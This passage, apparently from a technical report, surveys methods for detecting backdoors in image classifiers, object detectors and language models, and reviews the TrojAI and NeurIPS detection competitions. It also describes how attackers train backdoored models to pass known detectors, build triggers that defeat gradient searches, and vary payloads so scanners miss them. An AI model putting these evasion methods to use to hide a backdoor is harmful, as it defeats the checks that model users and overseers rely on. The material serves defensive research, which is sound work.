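Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense*, tried to make the search end on real tokens. Their method, DBS, also blends the whole vocabulary, but it gradually forces the blend towards a single token at each position in the trigger. Each token j has an adjustable score w, which the following formula turns into a share of the blend:

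share of token j = exp(w_j / λ) / Σ exp(w_k / λ)

The sum runs over every token in the vocabulary, so the shares add up to 1. λ is now the temperature, which controls how evenly the shares are spread. Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 2, their shares are about 51%, 31% and 19%. At a temperature of 0.25, the first token has 98% of the blend and the third has almost nothing.

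At a high temperature the search is easy, but it tends to end on a blend that matches no real token. Such blends can force a label in clean models too, which would cause many false alarms. A low temperature produces real tokens, but the search easily gets stuck on one that doesn't work. DBS starts with a high temperature and checks the loss at regular intervals. If the loss is below a set bound, DBS halves the temperature and continues from the current blend. Otherwise, it multiplies the temperature by five, up to a maximum of 2, and adds random noise to the scores to get the search unstuck.

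The attacker trained the model to respond reliably to the trigger, so the true trigger should have a very small loss. A search that ends with a large loss has almost certainly missed it and can backtrack. Most optimisation problems lack such a check, so nobody can tell whether a solution is the best one or just better than its neighbours.

DBS also needs a different final test from Neural Cleanse. A classifier that sorts reviews into positive and negative has only two labels, and their two trigger sizes are always equally far from the median, so both labels would have an anomaly index of 0.67 no matter how small one of the triggers was. DBS instead flags a model if the best trigger it finds has a loss below a threshold, which Shen and colleagues set using models already known to be clean or backdoored. A defender without such models would have to guess the threshold.

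Reese and colleagues report that the evaluation covered 1,584 models from the TrojAI programme and 120 with more sophisticated backdoors. On the TrojAI models, Shen and colleagues report accuracy between 90.5% and 97.5%, depending on the task and the set of models, and average times of about 200 to 600 seconds per model. The researchers also used the recovered triggers to repair 60 backdoored models by retraining them, which cut the average success rate of the attackers' own triggers from about 98% to about 6%.

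On the 120 other models, DBS was 95% accurate for triggers based on sentence structure and 100% for those based on synonyms. For triggers that work only when every word is present, it was 87.5% accurate, and the researchers had to choose a different threshold to reach that. Each figure comes from just 40 models. The researchers appear to have picked the thresholds after seeing the results, so the method would probably do somewhat worse on new models.

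### How the cost grows

Neural Cleanse runs a separate search for every label. On the face recogniser with 1,283 labels, each search took 14.6 seconds on average, and the full scan took 5.2 hours on one graphics processor. Wang and colleagues estimated that scanning their more complicated models could take up to 17 days.

Computing time rises much faster if the trigger affects only one kind of input, such as photographs of one particular person, because the defender then has to search every pair of original and target labels. With 1,283 labels there are more than 1.6 million pairs, which would take about nine months at 14.6 seconds each. Wang and colleagues suggested that searching groups of labels together could avoid most of this work, but left a detailed evaluation for later.

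A backdoor's mask often shrinks quickly, which makes it easy to save some scanning time. Wang and colleagues stopped the searches early, then finished them only for the 100 most promising labels and, for comparison, another 100 chosen at random. This cut the scan of the face recogniser from 5.2 hours to 1.3 and still identified the right label. Reese and colleagues describe a more flexible method, K-Arm, that repeatedly chooses which label to work on next. It favours labels whose masks are small or shrinking fast, but sometimes picks one at random. In one model, the attacker's label still had a larger mask than many others until the fifth round, so a scanner that discarded labels after the first round might have missed it. K-Arm reduced scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with Neural Cleanse and ABS.

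ABS avoids searching every label, so it saves the most time when there are many. In Liu and colleagues' scans of one type of network with ten labels, ABS took about 21 minutes and Neural Cleanse took 23. With 43 labels, ABS took 26 minutes and Neural Cleanse took 14 hours. But ABS has to stimulate every neuron, so its running time grows with the size of the network. It took about five hours to scan a large face recogniser with 2,622 labels, which Neural Cleanse had not finished scanning after 96 hours.

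Triggers are even harder to reconstruct for object detectors. These draw a labeled box around each object in a picture, so an attacker can change the label of one object and leave the rest alone. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2024) point out in *ODSCAN* that the defender has to consider which boxes the attack affects and whether it moves them. A detector with 80 classes has 6,320 pairs of original and target classes, and just 20 possible trigger positions would raise that to 126,400 combinations.

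The TrojAI organisers allowed ten minutes per model in their first object-detection round. Reese and colleagues report that existing scanners such as ABS and Neural Cleanse, adapted to the task, took an average of 50 hours, 300 times the limit. ODSCAN needed only a few hundred seconds. It first uses a few clean images to choose the most suspicious-looking pairs of classes. For each pair, it places a trial trigger near objects of the original class and optimises it for a few steps against all the boxes. It then focuses on the boxes whose predictions have begun to shift most strongly towards the target class, updating this selection as it searches.

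ODSCAN also restricts the trigger to polygons, since an attacker fooling a camera in the physical world will probably use a patch. On 594 models, 304 of them clean, it had an average accuracy of 94%, compared with 61% for the adapted scanners. To save time, its first step discards some pairs of classes, so it can miss a backdoor if it discards the right pair. Scores near the threshold are also hard to interpret, because the triggers it recovered from backdoored models often worked only 50% to 70% of the time, and some patches worked more than half the time in clean models. ODSCAN therefore also considers how confident the detector is in the forced label.

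### When the search can succeed

All these scanners start with a list of possible outputs and run one search for each, which is manageable even with 1,283 labels. A language model that writes free text has no such list, so the defender may have to discover the payload as well as the trigger.

The search also relies on a trigger having much the same effect on many inputs, because it looks for a single change that works across a set of clean examples. Shen, Cheng and colleagues found in *Django* that this doesn't hold for object detectors, where a trigger can affect some examples more than others. Other backdoors need two triggers at once. Reese and colleagues describe models that answer questions about pictures and misbehave only if one trigger is in the picture and another is in the question. Searching for both together raised the ROC-AUC from 0.6 to 0.92. Several triggers for the same label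 are less of a problem. When Wang and colleagues planted nine, Neural Cleanse found only one at a time, but three rounds of finding a trigger and retraining the model reduced the success rate of all nine to below 5%.

Most methods also assume that the trigger is small or has a simple form, which makes the search faster but can cause it to miss other triggers. An Instagram filter, for example, changes the colours of the whole picture, and the change to each pixel depends on the picture. Even with all the training images, Neural Cleanse found only 17% to 33% of filter backdoors in Liu and colleagues' tests. ABS did much better because it could search for a simple transformation of the image instead of a patch. In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) looked for regularities in the model's internal features, where a filter can produce a consistent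 pattern even when the pixels vary. Reese and colleagues report a detection accuracy of 93% for this approach. The defender still has to choose which kind of trigger to search for, and may choose the wrong one.

Finally, the search needs a reasonably smooth path to the trigger. If half of a white square already makes "stop sign" slightly more likely, the gradient points towards the rest of the square. If nothing happens until the square is complete, the gradient gives no useful direction and the search is little better than guessing. Reese and colleagues explain that gradient searches work as often as they do because an ordinary backdoored model's output changes fairly slowly around inputs that contain the trigger. They also report that triggers built to remove this smooth path have defeated gradient-based searches, so a search that finds nothing can't show that a model is clean.

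## Can a backdoor be recognised from a model's weights or answers without finding the trigger?

A defender can also train a classifier on examples of backdoored and clean models, without looking for the trigger. This meta-classifier takes a whole model as its input and gives it a suspicion score.

To build a detector, the defender trains many clean models and many backdoored ones. The defender turns each model into a list of numbers, taken from either its weights or its answers to chosen inputs, and fits a classifier to tell the clean models' lists from the backdoored models' lists. The defender then makes the same kind of list for the suspect model and uses the classifier to score it.

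### Judging a model by its answers

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, used answers. Their method, MNTD, starts with 2,048 clean and 2,048 backdoored models that do the same task as the suspect. Each backdoored model has its own randomly chosen trigger, target label and share of poisoned data. The triggered inputs use the mask m and pattern t from Neural Cleanse, with an added transparency, α:

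x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · ((1 − α) · t + α · x)

An α of 0 gives a solid patch, and 0.9 gives a faint overlay. Varying all these settings makes the meta-classifier less likely to learn to recognise only one attack.

The defender then needs inputs, or queries, to run on every model. MNTD uses ten, which start as random noise. A classifier with ten labels returns ten scores per query, so each model is represented by 100 numbers. The defender calculates how changing each query would affect the meta-classifier's errors, and adjusts the queries and the meta-classifier together. This requires access to the internals of the 4,096 training models, but the defender only needs the suspect model's scores on the ten final queries.

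Xu and colleagues gave the defender just 2% of the original training data, so the defender's models were less accurate than the clean models under test (39% versus 61% on CIFAR-10). The meta-classifier still averaged a ROC-AUC above 0.97 across nine tests on images, speech, electricity records and film reviews. It also did well on some attacks missing from its training set, such as one that shifts every label to the next one. When the model under test had an architecture the meta-classifier had not been trained on, ROC-AUC fell to between 0.81 and 0.90, though the defender also had far fewer models for training the meta-classifier in that experiment.

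Kolouri, Saha and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Litmus Patterns*, developed much the same idea for image classifiers. They trained 1,000 to 2,000 models for each kind of classifier and tuned up to ten images. With ten images, the ROC-AUC was about 1.0 for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, 0.90 or 0.96 for traffic signs, depending on the architecture, and 0.92 for a harder set of photographs with many more labels. Untuned noise images scored only 0.54 to 0.59 on everything except the digits, so the tuning mattered. Kolouri and colleagues suggest that each tuned image becomes a collage of many possible triggers, and that a backdoored network is likely to react to it even if none of them is exactly right.

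These tests are very fast once prepared. MNTD needed about 14 hours to prepare for one task, then 2.6 milliseconds to check each suspect model. Kolouri and colleagues' test took about 20 milliseconds for a traffic-sign classifier, compared with 30 minutes for their version of Neural Cleanse.

Both teams also found that an attacker with full access to the detector could train a backdoored model to pass it. Xu and colleagues countered this by giving the meta-classifier random parameters, which the attacker can't know, and tuning only the queries. Against an attacker who knew everything else, this version had ROC-AUCs of 0.76 to 0.97.

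This approach is harder to apply to a language model. A classifier has only a few label scores, and they mean the same thing in every model trained for the task. A language model gives a probability to each of tens of thousands of tokens at every step of its answer. Its input is also made of words, which the defender can't tune gradually. For film reviews, Xu and colleagues avoided this problem by tuning embeddings instead of words, but an ordinary text interface wouldn't accept embeddings as input.

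### Looking for traces in the weights

Weight analysis looks for statistical signs of a backdoor in a model's parameters, usually without running the model. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin and colleagues, 2024) tested this on image classifiers from TrojAI. The average size of the weights separated clean models from backdoored ones no better than chance, although a backdoored model might be expected to have larger weights because it has to react strongly to a small cue. A classifier trained on separate measurements of the size of each layer's weights was right 64% of the time, though nobody had a good explanation for the pattern.

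There is a better explanation for the special case in which a trigger forces every image to the same label. The part of the final layer that computes that label's score then has to accept a much wider range of inputs than the others. Reese and colleagues report that this tends to leave unusually large positive weights there. *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (2021) presents a test that adds up the final-layer weights for each label and checks whether one total is an outlier, which requires no data. In the paper's evaluation on more than 650 models, the test caught 98% of the backdoored networks, with a false positive rate below 4%. There may be no such outlier in a language model, because its final layer computes scores for tokens and a harmful command can consist entirely of common ones.

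For other backdoors, TrojAI teams calculated many statistics for each layer and used a classifier to determine which ones mattered. These statistics were the minimum, maximum, mean and spread of the weights, plus histograms and singular values. A layer's singular values measure how much its weight matrix stretches inputs along each of its main directions.

### Why the order of the neurons matters

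A more direct method gives the classifier the weights themselves, but two networks can compute the same outputs with their neurons stored in a different order. For example, suppose a network has one input, two hidden neurons and one output. Neuron A multiplies the input by 4, and the output multiplies A's result by 2. Neuron B multiplies the input by 1, and the output multiplies B's result by 3. For an input of 1, the output is 4 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 11. If the file lists B before A, the incoming weights change from (4, 1) to (1, 4) and the outgoing weights from (2, 3) to (3, 2), but the output is still 11.

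When training starts from random weights, two hidden neurons, A and B, are equally likely to end up in either order. Suppose A's incoming weight is 4 and B's is 1, and a backdoor raises A's to 5. A detector that reads only the first neuron's incoming weight gets 4 or 1 from clean models and 5 or 1 from backdoored ones, so its ROC-AUC is only 0.625, counting ties as half. If the detector sorts the weights first, the largest is always 4 in a clean model and 5 in a backdoored one, and the ROC-AUC is 1.0. The problem is much worse in real layers, since even ten neurons have 3,628,800 possible orders.

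Sorting also loses the information about which incoming weight goes with which outgoing weight. If the 4 were paired with the 3 and the 1 with the 2, the output would be 14 instead of 11, but the sorted lists would be the same.

The effect of sorting neurons depends on whether the models were trained from random weights or fine-tuned from a shared starting model. For four kinds of image classifier trained from random weights, Reese and colleagues report that sorting raised the ROC-AUC from 0.54 to 0.87, from 0.71 to 1.0 and from 0.44 to 0.90, and left the fourth at 1.0. For three architectures fine-tuned from a shared starting model, it lowered the ROC-AUC from 0.96 to 0.94, from 1.0 to 0.80 and from 0.98 to 0.81. Models fine-tuned from the same start probably keep their neurons in much the same order, so sorting them removes useful information for no benefit.

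Singular values and histograms ignore neuron order too. One TrojAI team built a neural network that takes whole weight matrices as input but gives the same output whatever the neuron order. Reese and colleagues report that it reached a ROC-AUC of 0.80 on small malware detectors, compared with 0.67 for histograms. But analysing ten layers of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, which are small for a language model, needed more than the 24 gigabytes of memory on the team's graphics processor.

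### How well a linear classifier works

Huster and colleagues used a linear classifier, which multiplies each selected weight θ by a coefficient c and adds up the results:

score = b + c₁θ₁ + c₂θ₂ + … + cₙθₙ

The function 1/(1 + e^(−score)) turns the score into a probability that the model is backdoored. A model may have hundreds of millions of weights, so the researchers first chose up to 25 layers or other blocks of parameters that were each informative on their own. From these they took the 1,000 weights whose individual ROC-AUCs were furthest from 0.5.

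If all the models came from one known starting model, the researchers also subtracted its weights from each model's weights and rescaled the differences. A weight that moved from 0.50 to 0.53 becomes 0.03 before rescaling, so the classifier's input reflects the change from fine-tuning rather than the much larger original value. For question-answering models, this raised the ROC-AUC from 0.90 to 0.97.

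Reese and colleagues report the following ROC-AUCs for this classifier and for one based on summary statistics. The second column gives the number of labelled models available for training.

| Type of model | Labelled models | Summary statistics | Linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | 288 | not given | 0.99 |
| Object detectors, 2022 | 144 | not given | 0.96 |
| Object detectors, 2023 | 121 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
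| Question answering | 120 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Reinforcement learning, first set | 238 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Reinforcement learning, second set | 222 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

These are good results for methods that never run the model, except on the 2023 object detectors, where the linear classifier was close to guessing. Trigger inversion reached 0.93 on the same set. The backdoors in those detectors were more varied, which may have made their traces in the weights less consistent. A shortage of training models can't fully explain the classifier's poor result, because the question-answering set was just as small and the results there were good.

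A method can also work well on one set of models and less well on a similar set. The summary statistics gave a ROC-AUC of 0.99 on two sets of malware detectors but 0.72 on a third.

### Why large models and small training sets are a problem

Reese and colleagues found that detection got worse as models grew, even with the same dataset and type of trigger. They caution that architecture and the number of features also affected the comparison. But size itself could plausibly make detection harder, because a larger model can spread a backdoor over more weights.

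Suppose a backdoor has to add 1 to a neuron's total input when the trigger appears, and ordinary training moves each weight randomly by about 0.01. If the backdoor uses 100 weights with equal inputs of 1, each weight has to move by 0.01. A detector that added up the changes in exactly those weights would measure a total shift of 1, compared with random variation of about 0.1 (0.01 × √100). If the backdoor uses 10,000 such weights, each has to move by only 0.0001. The total shift is still 1, but the random variation is also about 1, so even this detector would often miss the backdoor.

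The defender has to work out which weights to add up, and with few training models can easily pick the wrong ones. If there are ten clean and ten backdoored models, the ten with the highest values of a given weight could be any of 184,756 sets. Two of those sets, the all-clean and the all-backdoored, separate the groups perfectly, so a weight unrelated to the backdoor has a 1 in 92,378 chance of doing so. Out of 100 million unrelated weights, about 1,080 would separate the groups perfectly by chance. These could fill all 1,000 places in Huster and colleagues' selection, and the resulting classifier would do no better than chance on new models.

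Adding more training models quickly removes the perfect coincidences, but many weaker ones remain. Testing the classifier on models it hasn't seen will reveal the problem, though this uses up models the defender could have trained on. Backdoors are much easier to detect in small networks. For simple networks that classify clothing images, Reese and colleagues report a ROC-AUC above 0.95 with 20 training models.

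### What this would take for a language model

To train this kind of detector for modern language models, each training example must be a fine-tuned language model. Suppose the model being tested has 7 billion parameters and each fine-tune takes ten hours on one graphics processor. Producing 4,096 models, as many as MNTD used, would take almost 41,000 hours, or 4.7 years, on a single processor. Storing them at two bytes per parameter would take 57 terabytes. A set of 120 models, the number used for question answering, would take 50 days and 1.7 terabytes, which many companies could afford. But the question-answering models were much smaller, and 120 might not be enough for models of this size.

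One TrojAI team fine-tuned 110 language models with roughly 7 to 8 billion parameters, about half of them backdoored, to test a different kind of scanner. The team started from four base models, and a linear weight classifier needs a separate training set for each. For one of the four, Google's Gemma-7B, the team had ten clean models and ten backdoored ones. By the calculation above, about 76,000 out of 7 billion weights unrelated to the backdoor would each separate those 20 models perfectly by chance.

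Some of the models a defender trains will also be unusable, because a backdoored model has to perform its normal task well and respond reliably to its trigger. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* page offers models that TrojAI trained but didn't use in its published rounds. Some were extras, and others failed the requirements for accuracy or attack success. For one set of language models, Reese and colleagues required every trigger to work more than 95% of the time.

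The defender also has to guess which kinds of backdoor to include in the training set. A classifier trained only on backdoors that produce rude sentences may not recognise one that uploads credentials. A bigger problem is that the starting model's publisher may have planted a backdoor before releasing it. Every fine-tune the defender makes may then inherit that backdoor, including those labelled clean, so the classifier would learn to ignore it and detect only the backdoors the defender added. Avoiding this could mean training the clean models from scratch, which takes far more compute than fine-tuning.

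A high score from weight analysis doesn't reveal the trigger, so Reese and colleagues suggest using weight analysis as a quick first screen and trigger inversion to confirm the result. This saves time when there are many models to check, but if the screen misses a backdoor, trigger inversion won't be run on that model.

### Adapters are a cheaper case

The defender needs much less storage if the model being checked is an adapter for a base model that the defender already trusts. The most common kind of adapter, LoRA, stores its change to a large weight matrix as the product of two thin ones. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million entries, but a rank-8 LoRA update to it needs only 65,536 numbers. If an adapter changes two such matrices in each of a model's 32 layers, 4,096 adapters would take up about 34 gigabytes, compared with 57 terabytes for the same number of full models. The defender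 still has to run the full model to train the adapters.

Adapters also avoid two difficulties with whole models. An adapter contains only the changes from fine-tuning, so there is no need to subtract the base model's weights, and its neurons are in the same order as the base model's.

*Z-PEFT* (Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues, 2026) used PADBench, a public collection of 13,300 clean and backdoored adapters. The researchers expected backdoors to leave unusually structured changes in the weights, because a backdoor is a narrow rule that has to override the model's normal behaviour. Their detector examines each attention head, one of the parallel units that a layer uses to relate tokens to each other. For each head, it records the eight largest singular values of the adapter's change and eight summary measures. One of these measures is the largest singular value's share of the total, which is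 0.8 for singular values of 8, 1 and 1, and 0.4 for values of 4, 3 and 3. A linear classifier then learns which combinations of measures suggest a backdoor.

Z-PEFT's ROC-AUC was 0.999 when the training set included the same kinds of attack as the test set. In a harder test, on adapters that sort news articles by topic, it learned from three attacks and had to recognise a fourth. Its ROC-AUC was between 0.91 and 0.99, depending on which attack was left out. PEFTGuard, an earlier detector that reads all of an adapter's weights, averaged 0.84 on this test. Z-PEFT took 31 minutes, while PEFTGuard reached its 24-hour limit before completing three passes through the training data, so PEFTGuard might have done better with more time.

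*Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) proposed a method for screening shared adapters that needs even less computation. In Pitzalis and colleagues' comparison, it used five summary numbers from a single layer and finished in under two minutes, but its average ROC-AUC was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing.

Z-PEFT also failed on some unfamiliar adapters. On one attack against instruction-following models, its ROC-AUC was 1.0 when the training set included that attack and 0.64 when it didn't. It did worse than chance on AdaLoRA, a variant that divides its capacity unevenly between layers, when the training set had no AdaLoRA examples. The ROC-AUC was 0.26, meaning that clean adapters scored higher than backdoored ones about three times out of four. To correct this by reversing the scores, a defender would already have to know that they were backwards.

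The method may therefore suit a model hub that can keep adding new attacks and adapter types to its training set. But an attacker can look for one the hub hasn't included, and Pitzalis and colleagues didn't test attackers who deliberately imitate clean adapters. PADBench covers only changes to two kinds of attention matrix, and its tasks are text classification, question answering and instruction following, with no tool calls.

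### One model and nothing to compare it with

Many defenders have one suspect model and no labelled models. They could train only clean models and flag a suspect model if it looks different from them, which would avoid guessing the attack. Xu and colleagues tried this with MNTD, and the results varied widely. The ROC-AUC was almost 1.0 for one attack on electricity records, 0.62 for patches on handwritten digits, and no better than guessing for film reviews.

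Reese and colleagues describe a different test, which they call one of the most successful low-data methods. It uses distillation, which trains a new model, the student, to imitate the answers of an existing one, the teacher. The defender distils several students from the suspect model and compares their weights with the suspect's using L1 norms. The L1 norm of a set of weights is the sum of their sizes, ignoring signs, so weights of 3, −1 and 0.5 have an L1 norm of 4.5. A statistical test then looks for discrepancies between the suspect and its students, which appear when the suspect is backdoored.

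This is probably because the students are never trained on the trigger. They train on the suspect model's answers to ordinary inputs, so they copy its normal behaviour but not the hidden rule or the weights that support it. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) found that earlier backdoors in language models mostly failed to pass to students, and attributed this to the triggers being rare in the distillation data.

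But a student can also differ from a clean teacher, because it had less training or different data. Distilling several students shows how much they vary among themselves, but not how much a clean teacher normally differs from its students. To measure that, the defender would need some clean teachers, which the test was meant to do without. The test also takes a lot of compute for a large language model, since each student is another training run and has to learn enough of the suspect's abilities to make the comparison fair. TrojAI's evaluations didn't cover tool-calling agents or language models with more than about 7 billion parameters, so whether the test works on them is unknown.

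## What did the public detection competitions show?

Researchers who publish a detector often test it on backdoored models they trained themselves, so they know what kind of backdoor to expect. In a public competition, the organisers train the models and keep some of them secret. That makes the scores more believable, although the organisers still choose which backdoors to plant.

TrojAI worked this way from 2020 to 2024. IARPA lists four main contractors that built detectors: ARM, the International Computer Science Institute, Peraton and SRI International. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the tests. According to Reese and colleagues, the test teams trained 19,264 models for the rounds and backdoored about half of them.

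### How TrojAI worked

Each round covered one kind of model, and NIST usually divided the models into three sets. It published the training set so that teams could develop their detectors, and kept the test and holdout sets secret. Teams could submit a detector for scoring on the test set about every 12 hours. A team that submits often enough can gradually tune its detector to the test set without seeing it, and the holdout set was meant to reveal this.

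Teams packaged each detector in a container, a single file that holds a program and all the software it needs. NIST ran the container on its own machines, with no network connection, and published the scores. It withheld the test models so that teams could not examine each one by hand, because the programme wanted detectors that work automatically.

In the early rounds the main score was cross-entropy. The detector estimates the probability that each model is backdoored, and the penalty is −ln(q), where q is the probability it gave to the correct answer. Always answering 50% gives a penalty of 0.69 per model, and the early target was half of that, 0.345. A detector that is 99% sure a clean model is backdoored gets a penalty of 4.6, about the same as the total for 44 correct answers given with 90% confidence. Teams soon learned to avoid extreme probabilities, which improved their scores without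 improving detection. The programme eventually made ROC-AUC the main score, because it depends only on how the detector ranks the models.

The table gives results for seven rounds. In every row but the last, the score is the best that Reese and colleagues list for three teams using trigger inversion. Other methods sometimes did better. On the September 2022 image classifiers, for instance, trigger inversion scored 0.86 and the linear weight classifier scored 0.99.

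| Round | Kind of model | Training models | Test models | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Image classifiers | 1,000 | 100 | 0.91 |
| March 2021 | Sentiment classifiers | 1,656 | 504 | 0.95 |
| August 2022 | Object detectors | 144 | 144 | 0.96 |
| August 2023 | Players of a simple grid game | 222 | 296 | 1.00 |
| February 2024 | Network security models | 48 | 48 | 0.71 |
| April 2024 | Language models | 12 | 12 | 1.00 |
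| October 2024 | Instruction-tuned language models | 11 | 136 | below 0.6 |

NIST released fewer training models as the programme went on, because a real defender is unlikely to have a thousand labelled examples. The scores in the table still stayed above 0.9, except for the network security models and the last row.

### Why a good score didn't always carry over

NIST warns on its results page that a leaderboard score doesn't indicate a detector's quality beyond the dataset tested. Reese and colleagues tested this by swapping detectors and models between three image-classification rounds, held in August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021. One team's December detectors did well on the December models but poorly on those from the other two rounds. SRI's February detectors did well on the February models but failed to generalise to either earlier round. Some February detectors from a team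 including Purdue and Rutgers universities also worked well on the August models and tolerably on the December ones.

All three rounds used image classifiers, so they were a fairly easy test. Adapting a method from images to text, or from text to malware detectors, took the teams a lot of extra work.

Some detectors also overfit their training models. In the February 2021 round, three early submissions from the Purdue and Rutgers team did very well on the training models but poorly on the test and holdout models. The team's next submission did worse on the training models but better on the other two sets, and it met the target. The teams don't seem to have tuned their detectors to the secret test models, since their test scores were not much better than their holdout scores. NIST reported something similar in *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020) after the second round of 2020, when several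 teams also met the target on the holdout models.

The analysts also wanted to know what made a particular model hard to judge. For each of the better detectors, they fitted a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions about how a model was built and trained, to predict when the detector would be right. In the February 2021 round, a model's architecture shifted detection accuracy by only about half a percentage point. The number of passes through the training data shifted it by more than four points, and the share of training images containing the trigger by about eight. In an August 2024 round on detectors of Windows malware, the five best submissions were right about 61% of models trained with a learning rate below 0.001 and 50% of those trained with a higher one. (The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights.)

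These are correlations from a very sparse sample. For the February 2021 round, the analysts had about 300 models to study and counted roughly 900 million possible combinations of settings. A defender should still take the correlations seriously, because the attacker chooses the settings and the defender usually doesn't know them.

Combining detectors from different teams helped in the December 2020 round. The analysts trained a classifier on the outputs of 17 detectors from three teams, and its cross-entropy was 0.148. Classifiers limited to a single team's detectors did worse by at least 0.08. Detectors built by different teams probably make different mistakes, so a buyer of several detectors would do better to choose them from more than one team.

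### Perfect scores and an unsolved problem

Four teams achieved a ROC-AUC of 1.0 in the April 2024 language-model round, but that round was easier than the real problem in several ways. The final report says that large language models remain an unsolved security challenge, and that their huge number of possible inputs makes traditional detection methods computationally infeasible.

The triggers and payloads in the competitions were fixed strings. In an example from Reese and colleagues, the model had seen the trigger phrase "mercury laboratory thermometer" so often during fine-tuning that, given only "mercury", it would supply the other two words. Similarly, the first token of a payload made the rest very likely. A scanner can use this pattern to search for the payload without knowing the trigger, as BAIT, the method behind one of the perfect scores, did.

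The organisers then made the payloads less predictable. In newer models, the trigger was still a fixed word or phrase, but it changed the kind of answer the model gave. One model answered the question correctly and then went on to advertise an invented product, often one related to the question. It could write advertisements that were not in its training data, so there was no single hidden sentence to find.

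In the October 2024 round, which used instruction-tuned models, every submitted detector scored below 0.6. Their cross-entropy was above 1.0, so they would have done better by answering 50% for every model. The new payloads are a likely reason but may not be the only one. The teams had just 11 training models, and Reese and colleagues note that detectors generally did poorly on newer architectures.

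Model size is also part of the explanation. TrojAI's largest models had 9 billion parameters, while the report's scope includes models with tens or hundreds of billions. TrojAI's text triggers were also limited to words and short phrases placed somewhere in the input, with no equivalent of the colour filters that altered a whole image. Other researchers had already built a backdoor that responds to a topic, such as computer science, whatever words the user chooses. The test would not have covered the date condition in *SilentCall* either.

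Twelve test models is a very small sample. If six of them were backdoored, a detector that catches 80% of such backdoors in general would still have a 26% chance of catching all six (0.8⁶). Perfect scores from four teams are better evidence than a perfect score from one, but all four teams were tested on the same twelve models.

### Backdoors that work only some of the time

For the April 2024 round, NIST accepted a backdoored model only if every trigger in it worked more than 95% of the time. An attacker who can try repeatedly may accept a much lower success rate.

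Reese and colleagues therefore tried the detectors on models that NIST had trained but rejected because their backdoors were too weak. One set came from an August 2023 round on question answering, in which models pick the answer out of a passage. The measure of attack success was F1, which reflects how many words the model's answer shares with the attacker's. The official models scored at least 0.75 on triggered questions, while the weak ones mostly scored between 0.1 and 0.4 and none exceeded 0.6. The detectors performed almost as well on the weak models, with a median drop in ROC-AUC of less than 0.05.

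The language-model results were much less reassuring. The researchers took the four detectors with perfect scores and ran them on 12 models in which every trigger worked less than 95% of the time. Their scores on these models varied widely, and the worst detector did about as well as random guessing.

This is surprising because many of the question-answering backdoors seem to have been very weak, yet the detectors still found them. A possible explanation is that the language-model scanners depended on the payload being extremely predictable. If a model gives each token of a ten-token payload a probability of 99% once the previous token is in place, the probability of the whole payload is about 90%. At 80% per token, it falls to about 11%, and a scanner may no longer be able to distinguish the payload from ordinary text. A detector that looks for traces in the weights does not depend on this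 predictability. However, twelve models are too few to test this explanation, and the difference between the rounds may be partly luck.

### The Trojan Detection Challenges

Outside TrojAI, the NeurIPS machine-learning conference hosted contests in 2022 and 2023. Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues write in *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (2022) that they organised the first because few researchers had studied backdoors designed to be hard to detect. They added backdoors to clean image classifiers while keeping the networks as similar as possible to clean ones. They also trained the networks to respond only to the exact trigger, so that random patterns would rarely activate the backdoors.

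The 2022 contest scored detection, payload recovery and trigger recovery separately. For detection, entrants received 1,000 labelled networks and had to judge 1,000 others, half of them backdoored. For payload recovery, they had to name the label that each backdoor forced. For trigger recovery, they had to mark the position and shape of the trigger patch, but didn't have to reproduce the pattern inside it. The score measured how much the marked area overlapped with the true one. A separate track asked entrants to train 200 backdoored digit classifiers that a set of detectors would miss.

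The organisers compared entries with MNTD, ABS and Neural Cleanse. According to a notice on the *Trojan Detection Challenge* forum, all three performed about equally well, even though MNTD trains a meta-classifier and the other two reconstruct triggers. Mazeika (2022) announced on the contest's detection forum that many teams had beaten them. However, the contest was small, with at most 18 teams in its detection task, according to *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026), a report on a later competition.

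The 2023 contest moved to language models. The organisers planted about 1,000 triggers in a single model, each of which produced its own target text. They gave entrants the model and the target texts and asked them to find the triggers. The contest had separate tracks for two sizes of Pythia, a family of open models, according to *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*, by the winners of the smaller-model track. The smaller model had 1.4 billion parameters.

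Entrants received two scores. Recall measured how closely their triggers resembled the planted ones, based on shared sequences of words. The reverse-engineering attack success rate measured how well their triggers produced the target texts, whether or not the triggers resembled the planted ones.

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), a thesis-length account by another entrant, gives these results:

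| Method | Recall | Forcing the target text |
|---|---|---|
| Random sentences like the planted triggers | 0.14 | not given |
| PEZ | 0.105 | 0.052 |
| GBDA | 0.116 | 0.056 |
| UAT | 0.131 | 0.030 |
| GCG, best run | 0.167 | 0.987 |

The organisers' baselines were PEZ, GBDA and UAT, all existing methods for searching over text. GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) uses the gradient to shortlist replacement tokens at each position, tries many of them in the real model, and keeps the best. It could force the target text almost every time, but its recall was barely above that of random sentences, which score 0.14 because short phrases sometimes overlap by chance.

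Many other entrants also scored close to 1.0 at forcing the text, but the best recall in the contest was about 0.17. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024), another paper by participants, reached the same conclusion and added that the organisers may have made the backdoors easier to find than an attacker would. The entrants also knew every payload in advance, which gave them a large advantage over most defenders, and they still couldn't recover the triggers.

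### Natural triggers and false alarms

The 2023 result is less surprising given how many possible strings there are. A vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens allows roughly 10⁴⁷ different ten-token inputs. If one in 10³⁰ of them forces a particular output, about 10¹⁷ strings work, and the attacker planted only one of them. A search that stops at the first working string will almost certainly find one the attacker didn't plant.

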